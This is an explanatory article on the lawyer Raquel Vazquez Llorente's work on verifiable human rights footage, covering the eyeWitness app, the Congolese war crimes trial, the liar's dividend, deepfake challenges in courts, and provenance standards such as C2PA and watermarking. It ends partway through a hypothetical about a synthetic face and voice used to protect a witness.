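# Raquel Vazquez Llorente on deepfakes, provenance and trust in human rights evidence

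## From verifiable footage to deepfake policy

Raquel Vazquez Llorente is a Spanish lawyer who specialises in photographs, video and audio as evidence of war crimes and human rights abuses. She helped build eyeWitness to Atrocities, a phone app that records footage in a form courts can verify, and later worked on deepfakes and AI policy at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Most of her published work is about how to get real recordings believed when the people they incriminate have a strong incentive to call them fake.

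### Career

The International Bar Association (IBA), a global body for lawyers, launched eyeWitness in 2015. Vazquez Llorente was a Senior Legal Advisor there in the 2019–20 academic year, according to *Raquel Vázquez Llorente*, the Oxford Faculty of Law's profile from her two terms as a research visitor. By December 2021 she had moved to the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH). *ASP20 Side Event* (Srour, 2021) lists her as its Permanent Representative to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, and as head of its delegation in The Hague.

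Vazquez Llorente then moved to WITNESS, where her first title was Head of Law and Policy, Technology Threats and Opportunities, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Raquel Vazquez Llorente*, a biography on the funder's site. Under that job title she published *Coding Justice?* (2022), written with Wendy Betts, then the director of eyeWitness, and *Deepfakes in the Dock* (2024), which she wrote alone. She later became Associate Director. Just Security's *Raquel Vázquez Llorente*, an author page on a law and policy site, gives that later title and lists her past membership of the ICC's Technology Advisory Board and her seat on the advisory board of TRUE, a research project on deepfakes and trust in footage from ordinary people's phones.

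The evidence for a move to Google is thinner. Grupo BCC's *Raquel Vázquez*, a speakers' agency page, describes her as Europe lead on AI policy and governance for Google's Centers of Excellence and as a former Associate Director at WITNESS. The page is undated, and Grupo BCC is not her employer, so the move is probable but not officially confirmed. What she published at eyeWitness or WITNESS is not evidence of Google's position.

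### The terms

Synthetic media means images, audio or video generated or altered artificially, especially with AI. The AI-made pictures of Israeli refugee camps that circulated in October 2023 are an example. A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do, like the 2022 video in which a fake President Zelenskyy told Ukrainian troops to surrender. Many writers use "deepfake" more loosely, for any realistic AI fake.

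User-generated evidence is material that people record on their own devices and that may later be used in legal proceedings. Syrians produced a great deal of it by filming attacks on their towns with mobile phones, whether or not they intended the footage for court. Metadata is the data attached to a file, such as the time, place and device of recording. A phone gallery uses it to place photos on a map. Provenance is the record of where a piece of media came from and how it has changed. For a news photograph, this could include the camera, the time of the shot and the crop an editor made afterwards.

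Courts run into trouble when footage loses its metadata. Gallina, Romy and Gkioni, all current or former eyeWitness staff, point out in *A Journey through the Many Faces of Accountability* that Facebook, X, Signal and WhatsApp strip metadata from files sent through them. A video of an atrocity can therefore reach an investigator with nothing attached to show when or where it was filmed.

### How the eyeWitness app records

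The IBA's interest began with footage it could not authenticate. In 2009 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed a video of Sri Lankan troops executing Tamil prisoners. Sri Lanka's government called it fake and broadcast its own version, an early example of what writers now call the liar's dividend, the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing real evidence. Weiss (2018), in *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*, recounts how the IBA's executive director, Mark Ellis, repeatedly had to say of such clips that the conduct looked criminal but he could not authenticate the footage. The project started in 2011, and its staff then spent four years consulting lawyers, looking at existing tools and reading case law on admissibility, as Betts explained in TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019).

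They settled on controlled capture, which uses software that collects verification data at the moment of recording. The software also preserves the chain of custody, the documented history of who has held the evidence and whether anyone altered it.

The eyeWitness camera app runs on Android phones and looks much like the ordinary camera. When a user takes a photo, video or sound recording, the app also records the GPS coordinates, the date and time, the device's movement, and the cell towers and Wi-Fi networks in range. An analyst can check the GPS reading against those towers and networks.

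The app also computes a cryptographic hash of the recording, a short string of fixed length derived from the file's entire contents. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string is 256 bits long whether the file is a small photo or an hour of video. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file flips about half the bits of the hash. Nobody has published a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. The app stores the recording's hash at capture. When a file later arrives at the server, the system computes its hash and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the file is for all practical purposes the original recording. If they differ, something changed on the way, but the comparison doesn't show what changed or how much.

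Until upload, the app keeps the recording encrypted in a separate, passcode-protected gallery, so a soldier who searches the phone's normal photo folder will not see it. The user can disguise the app's icon, or delete the app and its contents in an emergency. Users upload the file directly to a server hosted by the data company LexisNexis, or send it on a memory card if they have no usable connection. JusticeInfo reported in *Mass atrocities?*, a survey of war crimes apps, that users can share their own copies only after this transfer, which gives eyeWitness a master copy for comparison. From then on, the system logs who opens the file and when.

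In the last stage, volunteer lawyers from commercial firms tag and describe each item, look for insignia, graffiti and remnants of ammunition, transcribe speech, and sort the material by theme, place and date. eyeWitness staff and volunteers then assemble dossiers for investigators. By June 2025, this work had taken more than 55,000 hours and produced over 104 dossiers, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025).

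A hash can show only whether a file has changed since the hash was made, so its timing matters. In *Making Your Metadata Matter Part 2* (2020), Betts and Vazquez Llorente told activists to ask when a documentation app generates metadata and who could have altered it before it reached its recipient. If an app makes the hash a day after filming, the filmer could have edited the footage in the meantime. Vazquez Llorente and Betts later made the same objection to tools that accept ordinary phone footage and register it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. The ledger can show that a video has not changed since it was registered, but not whether it was already a deepfake when someone uploaded it.

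### What a match proves

A matching hash shows that the file on the server is the file the phone recorded, and the sensor data are good evidence of where and when it was recorded. That is a lot compared with most conflict footage, but it is all the technology can establish on its own. The hash would still match if actors staged a killing in front of the app or, in principle, if someone used the app to film a deepfake playing on a monitor. The data also cannot show what happened outside the frame or before the recording began, or who gave the order.

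Promotion of the app tends to blur this. The IBA's president, Jaime Carey, spoke in 2025 of "evidence that cannot be altered or challenged", and Gallina has described its authenticity as unquestionable to any judge. Carey is wrong that the evidence cannot be challenged, because any party to a trial may ask for documents that explain how the software works, and failure to supply them can put the evidence at risk. Vazquez Llorente made that point herself in 2021, with Chiara Gabriele and Kelly Matheson, in Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*. Betts has also been more careful, telling TRIAL International that audiovisual material "cannot stand alone in a trial".

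### The Congolese case

The Just Security article drew its lessons from the *Affaire Castro et Kizito*, the first trial to admit footage from the app. In May 2012, fighters of the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR) attacked two villages in South Kivu whose people they accused of backing a rival group. The FDLR is a militia with roots among Hutu refugees in eastern Congo. JusticeInfo, in *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, reported that the attacks killed 14 people at Lumenje and, nine days later, some 30 at Kamananga. TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019) puts the total at 48. A military tribunal tried two FDLR commanders, Gilbert Ndayambaje (alias Rafiki Castro) and Evariste Nizeyimana (alias Kizito), at Kalehe, near the villages, from 23 August to 6 September 2018.

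The app did not record the attacks, which took place three years before its launch. A local organisation had photographed the aftermath in 2012 with standard cameras, but the photographs lacked metadata to establish when and where they were taken. In 2017, the victims' lawyers and their partners went back with the app to corroborate some of the photographs. They recorded individual and mass graves and survivors' injuries. One lawyer filmed mass graves during a mission that July, and the tribunal saw an extract, according to *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*, a joint statement by WITNESS, eyeWitness and TRIAL International, the Swiss organisation that supported the victims.

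Authentication relied on the app's time and location data, the evidence that nobody had altered the files, and the custody record on the eyeWitness server. TRIAL International and WITNESS had also trained judges and lawyers to assess digital images. Gabriele told SciDev.Net for *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019) that the footage showed the extent of the graves to judges who could not visit them for security reasons. A TRIAL International coordinator who was present said the atmosphere in the room "switched dramatically" when the images came up.

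On 21 September 2018, in Bukavu, the tribunal convicted both men of murder and torture as crimes against humanity and sentenced them to life in prison. It also convicted them of looting and burning. JusticeInfo's trial report classes these as war crimes, while Gallina and colleagues class them as offences under domestic law. The tribunal rejected the victims' claim that the Congolese state was also liable. It ordered the two men to pay $5,000 per victim of arson, $10,000 for looting, $15,000 for torture and $25,000 per murder, though such compensation orders often go unpaid.

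How much the footage contributed is uncertain. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) calls it "central to the convictions", but the firm's own lawyers worked on the project. Some months after the verdict, the full written judgment was still unavailable, and JusticeInfo concluded that nobody could tell how the video had counted. The claim of a "first" also needs qualifying. The joint statement announced the first use of video as incriminating evidence in the country, but Gabriele, whose organisation co-signed it, said afterwards that Congolese trials had used audiovisual evidence before, and that the novelty was an app that could document verification and custody. The case firmly establishes that a court trying crimes against humanity admitted controlled-capture footage and convicted. But the ruling came in 2018, before AI image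 generators were in general use, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat the same footage if a defence lawyer claimed it was a deepfake.

Vazquez Llorente was international counsel, alongside Gabriele and Matheson, and worked with Congolese lawyers and human rights defenders. She has disclosed this interest when recommending the app. The three kept the short video they prepared for court cheap and low-tech so that Congolese groups could make the next one without foreign software or experts.

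### The record since 2018

In *Deepfakes in the Dock*, Vazquez Llorente ranked controlled capture as the most useful form of provenance for international criminal justice, ahead of tools that attach helpful markers to a file but do not maintain custody of it throughout its life. She added that eyeWitness was the only off-the-shelf product that met the criteria and had "successfully been tested in a court of law".

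The part about eyeWitness holds up, with a qualification. The International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness* (2025) reports four more court cases that used its footage, all in Kharkiv, Ukraine. Three were compensation claims over damaged commercial property. In the fourth, a company challenged a tax decision because bombing had destroyed its office and records, delaying its filing. These count as tests in a court of law, but none was a criminal trial. The IBA's tenth-anniversary list of achievements names only one criminal conviction, the Congolese one, so the record does not support describing the app as proven in multiple criminal trials. It is harder to tell whether eyeWitness is still the *only* such product, because the IBA's releases do not cover how competitors' footage has fared in court.

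In Nigeria, by comparison, users documented more than 70 attacks on farming communities with the app between 2019 and 2023. As of August 2023, according to Gallina and colleagues, none of those attacks appeared to have led to a prosecution, even where victims had identified suspects. Verified footage removes one obstacle to a trial, but the state must still be willing to prosecute.

### Too few users, too little training

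Vazquez Llorente's own criticism of these tools starts with adoption. A controlled-capture app protects only what people film with it, so they must have heard of it, installed it and remembered to open it under shelling. She and Betts wrote in 2022 that people in a conflict zone often use the normal phone camera instead. The figures support this observation, since the app gathered just over 85,000 photos, videos and audio recordings in its first ten years, while YouTube alone held over four million videos of the Syrian war by 2019. Nearly two-thirds of the app's recordings came from Ukraine, where the Prosecutor General had endorsed it.

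Her other complaint is that both the people who film and the lawyers and judges who handle their footage need more training. People who film often do not know what a prosecutor needs. To prove that a murder was a crime against humanity, the prosecution must also show a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which close-ups of one body cannot do. Lawyers and judges have to understand the metadata well enough to question it. Gabriele, Matheson and Vazquez Llorente warned that if only the prosecution can do so, the defendant's right to a fair trial suffers. eyeWitness has run more than 900 training sessions, but it had five London staff in 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice* (2025). Long partnerships like the one that worked in Congo are expensive and still rare.

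Anonymity creates another problem, which better outreach would not solve. The app accepts anonymous submissions, which may keep a filmer alive, but investigators want to know who held the camera, and a defendant has a right to know who the accuser is. Vazquez Llorente and Betts argued that designers cannot fully satisfy both the need for anonymity and the need for identification. An organisation that collects names may have to disclose them, perhaps to a hostile government with a subpoena. Without names, it cannot go back to the filmer to ask whether a video given for a UN report may also go to a criminal court.

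By 2023 her work at WITNESS had turned to generative AI. That March the organisation brought more than 20 journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists from six African countries to Nairobi to discuss the technology's threats and uses, and she co-wrote the account that WITNESS published in May. Controlled capture is little help with most of the footage such people handle, because it was filmed with ordinary cameras and posted online.

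## Denial of real footage and the rules of evidence

Anyone incriminated by a real phone video can claim that a computer made it. In *Deepfakes in the Dock*, Vazquez Llorente called this a larger threat than the risk that people will believe fakes. The idea goes back to two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who warned in 2018 that deepfakes would create a "liar's dividend". They reasoned that the more the public knows about fake video, the easier it becomes for people caught on real video to claim it is fake.

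### How the argument works

The argument is that people know convincing fakes exist, so a claim of fakery no longer sounds absurd. Making the claim takes one sentence and no evidence. To answer it, someone has to find the original file, trace the person who filmed it, match the buildings to satellite images and perhaps pay a forensic expert. That work falls on the people with the least power. When a village group films an attack, for example, it has to prove the video is real, while the army responsible only has to keep denying it.

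The argument that real footage will lose its force depends on a usually unstated premise that people who hear a denial will give it weight even when nothing supports it. Voters, social media users and judges may differ a great deal on that, so the argument could hold for some audiences but not others.

*Truth, Trust, and AI*, a 2024 Just Security article presenting joint findings from WITNESS and the TRUE project, distinguishes several kinds of damage. Plausible deniability is the ability to claim credibly that any real recording is a deepfake, which makes the liar's dividend possible. Plausible believability means that supporters accept realistic false media that fits what they already think. Someone convinced that an army would never shoot prisoners may dismiss a real video of it doing so as fake, then share a fake video of the enemy shooting prisoners. "Reality apathy", a term from the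 technologist Aviv Ovadya, describes people giving up on telling true from false. The article uses "epistemic injustice" for the unequal burden of proof, under which the least powerful are often the least believed.

The article doesn't treat the danger of fakes being believed as minor, since plausible believability is a case of it. It ranks the two dangers for the courtroom and calls that ranking a hypothesis for TRUE to test, whereas *Deepfakes in the Dock* had stated it as a fact.

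### Gabon, 2018

In late 2018, the office of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, released a video of him, partly to counter claims that he was ill. The opposition dismissed it as a deepfake, and an attempted military coup followed. Experts never all agreed on whether AI had altered the video, though Vazquez Llorente thinks it probably was not a deepfake. She writes that the dismissal precipitated the coup, but this is hard to establish because soldiers who rebel against an ailing president may have other reasons.

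Only half of the argument fits this case. The video was easy to deny, and nobody produced conclusive proof. But people were disbelieving a head of state with a press office, and the opponents who called the video fake may have believed what they said, so nobody clearly benefited from a liar's dividend. The Gabon case does show that a genuine recording can fail to reassure anyone if the people releasing it have already lost the public's trust.

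In Myanmar in 2021, Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon, confessed on camera to giving Aung San Suu Kyi gold and cash, and critics accused the junta of using a deepfake. Vazquez Llorente judged it more likely that he had spoken under duress. If so, the confession had no value as evidence even though the footage was real.

### Does denial work on the public?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested how Americans respond when politicians call real scandals fake. Its five survey experiments involved 15,287 adults, who read about or watched one of four former politicians making an embarrassing or insensitive remark. The scandals were real, but the researchers wrote the politicians' replies. In most of the experiments, some respondents saw no reply, while others saw one claiming that the story was fake. One version of this claim stressed how hard it is to know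 what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

In the two studies that compared text with video, from February 2021 and November 2022, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician when used against written reports. The increase was between 0.15 and 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the standards of political psychology. In the first study, about 44% of respondents opposed the politician when the politician did not reply, compared with 32–34% after a false claim. Neither version had a significant effect against video in 2021. In 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations against video, while stressing uncertainty still had no significant effect.

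Schiff and colleagues are not certain why the second video result differed. The share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, the later study ran just after the midterm elections, and the samples came from different survey platforms. If greater awareness of deepfakes was the cause, video has probably become easier to deny since. More reassuringly, false claims generally did not lower trust in the media, so one lie does not seem to produce reality apathy. The claims also worked only "at least as well" as a plain denial, so it is unclear how much calling something fake adds.

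A later experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring through a speech to a German sample of 182 people, most of them students. Participants were asked to imagine finding the video online with a claim that the speaker was drunk, and then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, but at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

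Comparing the lie with an apology makes lying look more effective, because an apology admits the offence and may itself lower a politician's rating, and no group in the experiment saw the video without a reply. An exploratory analysis by Grohmann and colleagues is consistent with this, since the belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap in ratings. The experiment shows that lying about a video can work better than confessing, which is compatible with the American finding that lying often does no better than silence.

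### Footage from wars

Both teams studied politicians' embarrassments, and nobody in the experiments answered the lie with evidence. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe what happens with footage of real violence. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some Iranian opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Later verification confirmed it was real.

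In Gaza, a displaced young man named Saeed Ismail was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, a common flaw in mass-produced textiles. He spent hours arguing that he existed. In May 2025, people also called a video from Rafah fake. It showed a crowd cheering for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid operation backed by the United States and Israel. The forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign of AI generation. Alimardani and Rigot consider the video real footage with a deceptive message, so critics had good reason to distrust its source even though the footage was not fake.

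In Minab and Gaza the accusations took almost no effort to make, but bereaved families and a hungry man had to answer them. The word "liar" fits less well, because the people behind the opposition accounts that called the graves fake had not bombed the school, and after decades of official deception in Iran, many of them may have believed what they wrote.

Fakes and denials can also reinforce each other. In April 2026 a commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a picture of the regime's killing of protesters that January. Fact-checkers exposed it, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the regime cast suspicion on genuine records of the killings. If they are right, ranking one danger above the other makes little sense outside court, because people who circulate fakes also give others an excuse to deny real footage. How often this happens is unknown.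 Alimardani, who works at WITNESS, and Rigot describe striking cases but do not count them.

### The deepfake defence in court

Judges can demand evidence for a claim that footage is fake and disregard the claim if no one provides any. The TRUE project (Trust in User-generated Evidence) has reviewed international and domestic case law to see how often lawyers make this claim. According to the Just Security article, lawyers challenge user-generated evidence in many ways but rarely suggest that AI made it.

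One exception was a photograph in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, a case between states at the European Court of Human Rights. It showed a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, holding a gun in front of a column of tanks, and came from his profile on VK, a Russian social network. The picture had been used to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks from Russia into Ukraine in 2014.

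There were two versions of the picture, and only one showed the number 758 on a tank. Russia argued that the discrepancy pointed to manipulation. It added that a slight halo around Tarasov might indicate a montage, and that the column might be a single vehicle copied several times. It later emerged that Tarasov had replaced his original profile picture with the version that lacked the number. Someone had indeed edited one of the pictures, but to remove the number rather than add it.

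In its decision of November 2022, the court's Grand Chamber noted this explanation and found that Russia's other objections raised only "potential" fakery, which fell "quite significantly short of establishing that the photograph has been fabricated". The case is a limited test of the deepfake defence, since Russia alleged old-fashioned montage more than AI generation, and no individual stood trial.

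At the criminal trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, his lawyer made a more direct claim, suggesting to the jury that incriminating evidence might be a deepfake. The jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022.

Rebutting a challenge can take a lot of work. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) describes how the ICC dealt with disputed videos in its 2024 *Al Hassan* judgment, which concerned crimes in Mali. The prosecution had not formally authenticated the videos, but the judges found them reliable because a witness recognised some of the places, a geolocation expert identified the same likely locations, another expert analysed the metadata, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes. Small human rights groups usually cannot gather as much supporting evidence as an international prosecutor can.

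McDermott and colleagues also interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 sitting and one recently retired, for TRUE between October 2022 and March 2025. Nine already knew the term "deepfake". The judges did not expect deepfakes to make it easier to get real evidence excluded. One pointed out that the test is reasonable doubt, not all doubt, so a lawyer could not discredit a video just by calling it a deepfake. They disagreed about the burden of proof. One would make the party relying on a video prove it real, while another thought this wasteful when nobody contests the video. Only one of the 12 wanted new admissibility rules.

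These interviews are useful evidence of how ICC judges think, but they record judges' predictions about their own behaviour. The interviewers also reassured one judge that a very convincing deepfake of typical war crimes footage would be rather difficult to make, which becomes less true as video generators improve. Another judge expected colleagues to be more demanding with footage from Ukraine than the court had been with phone videos from Timbuktu, which were filmed too early to be deepfakes.

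### Overwhelmed investigators and wrongful acquittals

*Deepfakes in the Dock* predicted that, if institutions did nothing, deepfakes would overwhelm investigators and let guilty people go free by casting doubt on authentic evidence. The warning about investigators is consistent with TRUE's findings, since a review of case law covers only footage that lawyers argued about in court, not clips that investigators set aside because they had no time to verify them.

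Overload also predates generative AI. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2021), Vazquez Llorente and Lindsay Freeman, a digital evidence specialist, examined how the volume, speed and instability of digital evidence would affect ICC trials. Four of the judges in the TRUE interviews raised concerns about volume. One imagined the International Bar Association choosing 1,000 of 15,000 eyeWitness videos for the prosecutor, and the defence then asking to see the rest.

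There is much less evidence for the prediction of wrongful acquittals. Neither *Deepfakes in the Dock* nor *Truth, Trust, and AI* names a guilty defendant who went free this way. An American civil case, *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), comes closer. A defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the defendant won, but the court then reversed the judgment. Nobody can tell how much the remark influenced the jurors, but juries may be more open than judges to an unsupported denial. The ICC, which Vazquez Llorente was writing about, has no juries, so the prediction is weaker there than in national systems that use them.

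### What the ICC could do

In her article, she asked the ICC to invest in provenance, detection and expertise. For provenance, she favoured controlled capture. Detection tools would help sort incoming material, but human analysts would have to judge whether it was authentic, because a clean result means only that the software found none of the signs it checks for. She wanted the court to train its staff and judges and to borrow specialists from governments, companies and bodies such as Justice Rapid Response, which lends experts to investigations. She also wanted the court's list of expert witnesses to include people who can explain synthetic media and digital signatures to judges.

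Vazquez Llorente expected the ICC to need companies' help with detection, and cited the prosecutor's existing work with Microsoft. That reliance now looks riskier. The United States has since imposed sanctions on ICC judges and prosecution staff, and McDermott and colleagues report that the threat of more led the court to replace Microsoft's office software with a European open-source product. A court that may investigate powerful states cannot count on keeping access to technology from companies based in them.

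Training seems a safer choice, and the judges in the TRUE interviews wanted more of it. In May 2024, WITNESS, Swansea University, the University of California, Berkeley and other partners released *Evaluating Digital Open Source Imagery*, a guide for judges and fact-finders. WITNESS's *Pioneering Guide Helps Judges to Navigate Digital Open Source Evidence* describes the guide's advice on authenticity, metadata and sources, and lists versions in English, Ukrainian, Arabic, French and Spanish.

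*Truth, Trust, and AI* combined this kind of education with a proposal on admissibility. It warned that a higher bar for admitting evidence could have adverse consequences, and suggested that judges instead set out what information should accompany a video, including its metadata, how and where it was found, and its chain of custody. A gap in that record could then count against the video without automatically excluding it. This matters to people who film under fire, whose footage often has such gaps. Canada has also turned to guidance for judges. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reported in October on an updated document to help the federal judiciary with AI tools and deepfakes.

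### The case for stricter rules

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it says it is, and a witness who knows the scene can provide it. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, thinks this standard needs to change. Courts have always seen fakes, Grimm said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, but "never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". Grimm and the law professor Maura Grossman proposed a new Rule 901(c).

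The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, decided in May not to recommend a deepfake amendment for now. It had found few examples of courts facing the problem, and only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges said they had dealt with it. Because rulemaking is slow, the committee is keeping its own draft of Rule 901(c) in reserve.

Under this draft, a party that calls an item a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. If it does, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Suppose a defendant says that a video of a beating is AI-generated. If the defendant offers no evidence, the prosecution only has to meet the ordinary low standard. If an expert testifies that the shadows are inconsistent with a real scene, the prosecution must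 meet the higher standard, and a witness who recognises the street will not ordinarily be enough.

The requirement for initial evidence addresses unsupported claims that footage is fake, much as the Strasbourg court did with the Tarasov photograph. The committee adds that judges can already stop lawyers from arguing that nobody can believe anything on video. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. Showing that forgery is easy does not prove that a particular item is forged. Vazquez Llorente opens *Deepfakes in the Dock* with William Mumler, who sold photographs that appeared to show customers with the ghosts of their relatives and stood trial for fraud in 1869. Another photographer demonstrated the trick with a ghostly Abraham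 Lincoln, but Mumler was acquitted.

The higher standard that follows is riskier for human rights footage, because a real video might fail it if the person who filmed it is anonymous or its metadata is gone. The draft would stop bare denials, but the initial requirement is modest enough that a well-funded party could meet it by hiring an expert. A mistaken result from a detection tool might also be enough.

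*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the draft was necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI and evidence. Waiting is reasonable if deepfakes are as rare in court as the survey suggests, but judges can report only the fakes that somebody spotted or alleged. Neither the survey nor TRUE's case law would include a fake that fooled everyone, so neither can establish that denial is the larger danger.

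Outside experts have begun to write stopgap guidance for international courts. Starling Lab's *Legal Experts Are Racing to Keep International Courts Ahead of AI* (2025) describes a meeting in The Hague that July, organised with the Fénix Foundation, a non-profit that works on technology for international justice. Participants drafted "Preliminary Guiding Principles" for immediate use by courts and investigators. One reason was that the Berkeley Protocol, a leading manual for online investigations, assumes a human source whose credibility someone can check, but AI can now invent a source along with years of consistent posts.

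In *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt*, Rewald, Simon and colleagues later set out eight "pillars" and explained four of them. Investigators should record the tools they used, corroborate footage with varied sources, establish its provenance and guard against being swayed by vivid images, for instance by examining a file's origin before watching it. The other four pillars, explainability, literacy, collaboration and independence, were not yet fully explained. Rewald and colleagues also warn that fear of fakes may lead practitioners to demand so much corroboration that good evidence goes unused. On provenance, they point to C2PA, a technical standard for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media, but note that courts have not yet adequately tested whether such records meet their admissibility requirements.

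## Provenance records and AI labels

Visible labels and invisible watermarks are simpler alternatives to C2PA, the standard for signed records of origin and editing. All three can indicate that AI made or changed a picture, but they fail in different ways and carry very different amounts of information.

### Labels, watermarks and signed metadata

A visible label is text or a symbol on the media or beside it, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. Viewers need no software to read it, but anyone can crop it out or cover it. A general label also doesn't show which part of a video is synthetic. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente (2023), in *Regulating Transparency in Audiovisual Generative AI*, describe edits that affect only a second or two of a video, part of a frame, or the sound but not the picture.

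An invisible watermark is a pattern in the media itself. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels too slightly for the eye to notice, but in a pattern that matching software can detect. The pattern can survive filters, colour changes and compression, though heavier editing may destroy it. A match indicates which company's generator probably made the image, but only people with the right detector can check for one. If the generator is open-source, a user may be able to remove the watermark by deleting the line of code that adds it. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente cite an estimate that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories by 2023. Meta's Stable Signature is designed to prevent such removal by building the watermark into the model.

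Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, in which a camera or program lists what it did and adds a digital signature. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the record since. Such a record is hard to forge but easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot. If the record is still attached, a viewer can learn much more from it than from a label or watermark, including the device, the date, each edit and any use of AI.

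### A C2PA record from camera to screen

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a burned market with a phone that supports C2PA. The phone computes a hash of the picture, as the eyeWitness app does, and records it along with the device, the time and perhaps the place. It then signs the record.

The photographer crops and brightens the picture in a program that also supports the standard. The program writes and signs a second record, which lists both edits, refers back to the phone's record and contains a hash of the new version. When a news site displays the picture, its software recomputes the hash, verifies the signatures and checks whether it recognises the signers. Readers can click on a small icon to see the history. If someone has since changed the picture with a program that ignores C2PA, the hash no longer matches and the software can warn readers.

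The signature shows who vouches for the record, often a phone maker or software company. Like a matching eyeWitness hash, it cannot rule out a staged scene. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente also point out that someone can sign another person's unsigned picture before its creator does and falsely claim the rights to it.

Platforms that strip metadata do so partly for privacy and security. If one removed the record from the picture of the market, viewers' software would give no warning, because it could not distinguish the picture from one that never had a record. Viewers could still recover the history if the publisher had stored a copy of the record in an online database and marked the picture with an invisible watermark that points to it. That works only if the watermark survives, someone maintains the database and the viewer's software checks it.

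### What Gregory and Vazquez Llorente proposed

Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, testified to the US Senate's commerce committee on 12 September 2023. The article, published that October, is based on his written testimony, so its positions are both his and Vazquez Llorente's.

Their main rule is that a provenance record should explain how someone made a piece of media without revealing who made it, because activists and survivors of domestic violence may need anonymity. They also feared that governments would use identity data for surveillance. For media made without AI, they wanted provenance to be opt-in, because the people most at risk from a record may also be the least able to use the technology safely.

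They opposed compulsory visible labels on all AI media "unless carefully thought through", but accepted them for narrower uses such as election advertising. Their main example was the AI Labeling Act, a US Senate bill. They liked its focus on how media is made and its use of metadata, but doubted that a "clear and conspicuous" disclaimer could work for every kind of edit. Users would decide whether an edit changed the meaning enough to need a label, but developers would be liable. Companies might respond by banning risky uses, including political satire.

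Their last proposal was to spread responsibility along the supply chain, from the developers of the underlying models to the businesses that deploy them. A watermark is of little use if the platform that receives the image can't read it. Going well beyond labelling, they also wanted testing before release, outside audits and human rights impact assessments.

WITNESS (2023) had taken much the same position in a submission to the US President's science advisers that July, which named Gregory and Vazquez Llorente as contacts. The submission extended responsibility to media outlets and platforms. WITNESS had co-chaired the C2PA taskforce on threats and harms, so it was assessing a standard it had helped to shape. In the submission, WITNESS presented C2PA as a way to trace a file's origins, possibly including who made it. The standard permits identity data but does not require it, so keeping to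 "how, not who" depends on lawmakers and product developers.

### Implied truth and implied falsehood

A provenance record can mislead even if it names no one. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente warn of "implied truth", when people believe media because it carries a signature, and "implied falsehood", when they distrust media because it has none. They compare a citizen journalist who films real events without provenance tools to a foreign state-sponsored television channel that signs everything it broadcasts. The channel's journalism may be unreliable even if its files are perfectly documented, but a viewer who relies on signatures will trust it over the citizen journalist.

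A signature on the Myanmar confession, for example, would not have shown whether it was made under duress. The logic is sound, but the article includes no experiment showing how often viewers make this mistake.

### A hypothetical witness

In a hypothetical case, a woman sees militiamen kill her neighbours and describes it on camera to a local human rights group. The militia still controls her town, so the group uses AI to give her a synthetic face and voice, leaving her words and expressions unchanged.

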